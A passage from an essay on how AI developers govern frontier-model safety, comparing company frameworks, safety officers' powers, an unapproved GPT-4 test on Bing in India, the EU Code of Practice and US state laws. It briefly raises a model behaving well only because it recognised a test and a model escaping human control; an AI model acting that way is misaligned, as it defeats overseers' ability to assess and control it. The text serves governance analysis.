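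Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds slightly below its more serious ones. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff are automatically required to analyse the risk and plan a response. If they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the more serious threshold, they may change the alert threshold as part of that response. This is reasonable if the original alert was badly calibrated. But Credit Suisse also raised Archegos's limits while Archegos was exceeding them, so requiring the consent of somebody who does not work on the model before changing the threshold would be safer.

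### Microsoft's executive officers

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates the risk that a model poses in areas such as cyberattacks as low, medium, high or critical. Once staff have added safeguards, they send a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme. They must argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. The executive officers or their delegates make the final decision.

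It helps that the decision belongs to the executives in charge of AI governance, not to whoever runs the product. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do, which gives them a reason to question a test that was unlikely to find anything. The framework's phrase "or their delegates" weakens this arrangement, because it would apparently let them delegate the decision to a product manager with a launch date to meet.

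At Microsoft, internal experts who are independent of the development team also decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, so the developers cannot avoid outside scrutiny by not asking for it. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework before the company adopts them, but this gives the officer less power than a right to reject them would.

Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. A safety officer worried about cyberattacks could cite this promise and a written threshold. An officer worried that a model might escape human control would have less to cite, because Microsoft is still working out how to test for that risk and how much of it to accept.

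### Meta's director and her supervisor

Meta published the current version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026 and described it as "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework makes one officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, responsible for carrying out risk assessments and preparing the public reports on each model. The director and the Chief AI Officer together assign each model a pre-safeguard risk level, which determines the security the model needs.

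The rules for the release itself are less clear. One passage lets either the Chief AI Officer or the director approve a model, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The most natural reading is that only the director needs the other's consent to release a model. She can ask for more tests or better safeguards, but the framework has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

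The Chief AI Officer also supervises the director, as the head of trading supervised the risk manager in an earlier example. This weakens even their joint decision on the risk level. In the two-signatory illustration, each person alone would approve 30% of unsafe releases. If the director's wish to stay on good terms with her boss raises the correlation between their errors to 0.8, the pair would approve about 26%, so her signature would add little.

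### Resources, reporting and escalation

None of these frameworks limits who may dismiss a safety officer. The table compares the four companies on three of the other features.

| Developer | Reporting line to the board | Resources | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates to the framework | No specific promise | Unspecified procedures |
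| Microsoft | Board oversight and independent internal audit | No specific promise | Staff can report concerns anonymously, with protection from retaliation |
| Meta | The board oversees compliance | The Chief AI Officer must ensure that the director has enough people, money and computing power | Reports of breaches go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director |
| Amazon | No rule | No specific promise | Evaluators must report any model that exceeds a threshold |

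Meta's promise on resources is the best of the four, and it explicitly includes computing power, which OpenAI's superalignment team struggled to get. But the Chief AI Officer decides how much is enough, and he presumably wants the same chips for training models.

His place on the list of recipients is harder to defend. A complaint that he had approved an unsafe model would go to him, although the internal governance function would see it too. Meta is still developing this protocol, so it could easily add a rule that nobody receives a complaint about their own conduct.

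At Amazon, a model that exceeds one of the company's thresholds automatically triggers a report from the evaluators to the senior vice president responsible for developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The vice president is likely to be committed to the release, but the other two have less reason to be. Amazon's senior leadership then reviews the safeguards and makes a "go/no-go decision". The framework does not specify which leaders take part, or what happens if the chief security officer objects to a release the vice president supports. The trigger also doesn't cover a model that falls just short of a threshold but still worries the evaluators.

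xAI's August 2025 framework proposed a "risk owner" for each of the main dangers, such as cyberattacks. A risk owner manages a danger, which is a first-line job, and somebody else still has to check her work. The version that xAI (2025) published that December covers malicious use and loss of control, and the company says it complies with California's AI safety law. xAI (2026) has since issued another version, in effect from 30 June. In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the updated frameworks of xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes lacked "clear decision authority" and genuinely independent audits. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, but its criticism fits the gaps in the Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks.

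### The test of GPT-4 in India

A company can bypass a safety board without overruling it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024. He said the board learned of it from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said they later received approval.

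OpenAI's directors apparently learned of the breach by chance. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist*, an employee mentioned it to a director after a long board meeting in which Altman had not raised it.

The test was small and is not known to have caused serious harm, but the board could not use its right to approve releases because nobody had told it about this one. The engineers may not have thought of a limited experiment on search traffic as a release. Approving the tests afterwards probably made things worse, because it showed that skipping the board had few consequences. A technical control would have been harder to bypass. For example, OpenAI could have blocked Bing's servers from using the model until the board recorded its consent.

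Microsoft now has a central process to verify before release that teams have dealt with the risks, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Its frontier framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops itself, but also applies to another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A light adaptation of a partner's model, like the one in Bing, might therefore fall under Microsoft's general AI rules instead.

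### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

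Commitment 8 of the safety chapter divides responsibility for these risks into four parts. A company can meet this part of the commitment by assigning them as follows:

- Oversight goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- Ownership goes to the executives who run research and product development.
- Support and monitoring go to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products.
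- Assurance goes to somebody such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the other arrangements work.

This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. The most valuable detail is that the executive who monitors risk must not also run the work that creates it. Meta's Chief AI Officer would not qualify for the monitoring role, though Meta hasn't signed the Code. Anthropic has signed, and its Responsible Scaling Officer does not seem to qualify either if he is still the chief science officer. In that case, Anthropic would need to give the monitoring job to another executive or justify a different arrangement, as the Code allows.

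Commitment 8 also requires companies to give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. It calls for a healthy risk culture, including channels for raising concerns and no retaliation against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The Code therefore provides for a reporting line, resources and some escalation rights, but lets the company decide how much money is appropriate and whether the monitoring executive can block a release.

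### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance practices. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. But the company chooses the practices, so either a powerful safety officer or a committee that only gives advice would probably satisfy the law. The penalty may also encourage lawyers to keep the descriptions vague, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

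The law's whistleblower rules are more specific and cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, which makes it much harder to defend the dismissal as restructuring than it was for employers of data protection officers.

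Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform officers and directors about reports every quarter. They need not inform an officer whom a report accuses. SB 53 gives oversight staff real escalation rights and some protection from removal, but lets the company decide their reporting lines, resources and decision rights.

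The removal protection is narrow, though. Suppose a head of safety asks for three more weeks of tests because the results are ambiguous, and the chief executive replaces her with someone more agreeable. Her request may not count as reporting a substantial danger, since she wanted the tests to find out whether there was one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it requires developers to publish a safety framework and lets them choose their own governance structure, as the California law does. Developers must also report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An officer can cite that deadline when a manager wants to wait, but the act appears to have no whistleblower section like California's.

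Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An audit could reveal that a company lacks any of the five features, though it would not by itself supply them. For instance, an auditor who cannot find a record of who approved a release may push the company to name someone. But a yearly audit will often come after the releases it examines.

In September 2026 six technology companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force. The committee could give safety officers a reporting line if they can meet it without management. The accord seems to let each company decide the officers' budgets, vetoes and job security.

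Neither SB 53 nor Commitment 8 requires a board to approve a head of safety's dismissal or budget, whereas an EU bank cannot remove its head of risk without its board's approval.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has argued that AI developers should adopt more of the risk management practices that banks already use. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), he suggests that researchers and product teams could be the first line; risk, legal and compliance staff the second; and internal auditors the third. This division of work could close gaps that appear when each team assumes another is handling a danger, and it could help the board oversee management.

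*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* makes a narrower proposal for internal auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. They would look for risk management practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. For example, an auditor could check whether the team testing a model for cyber capabilities had enough time and computing power, and whether anybody changed the threshold after seeing the results. Auditors could do much of this work without knowing how to train a model.

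Schuett acknowledges three limits of internal audit. It slows the company down, senior management can capture it, and its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work. The earlier evidence on auditors' career hopes and competence supports his last two concerns. Competence may be the harder problem for AI developers, because somebody who understands their models well enough to audit them could probably earn more by building them.

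A broader objection is that bank structures suit risks that companies can measure. Credit Suisse's risk managers could show in dollars how far Archegos had exceeded its limits. A safety officer at an AI developer may have to judge whether a model behaved well in a test only because it recognised the test. Meta lists this possibility among its threat scenarios, and Google DeepMind concedes that its risk assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. An auditor can confirm that staff ran every required test without knowing whether the tests would detect the danger.

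The objection is strong against numerical limits and automatic triggers, but weaker against the rest of the structure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, even where researchers are still developing the methods needed to analyse AI risks. Credit Suisse had the figures on Archegos, but nobody had to act on them by a fixed date, which was part of the problem. The features that protect an officer also matter more when the danger is hard to measure, because an officer who has only an ambiguous test result, rather than a clear breach of a limit, has to rely on her own judgement and is easier to dismiss.

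More worryingly, audits could give directors false confidence. A board that reads a clean audit report may conclude that a model is safe when the auditors established only that staff followed the procedure. Auditors could reduce this danger by reporting separately on whether the company ran its tests properly and on what those tests might miss.
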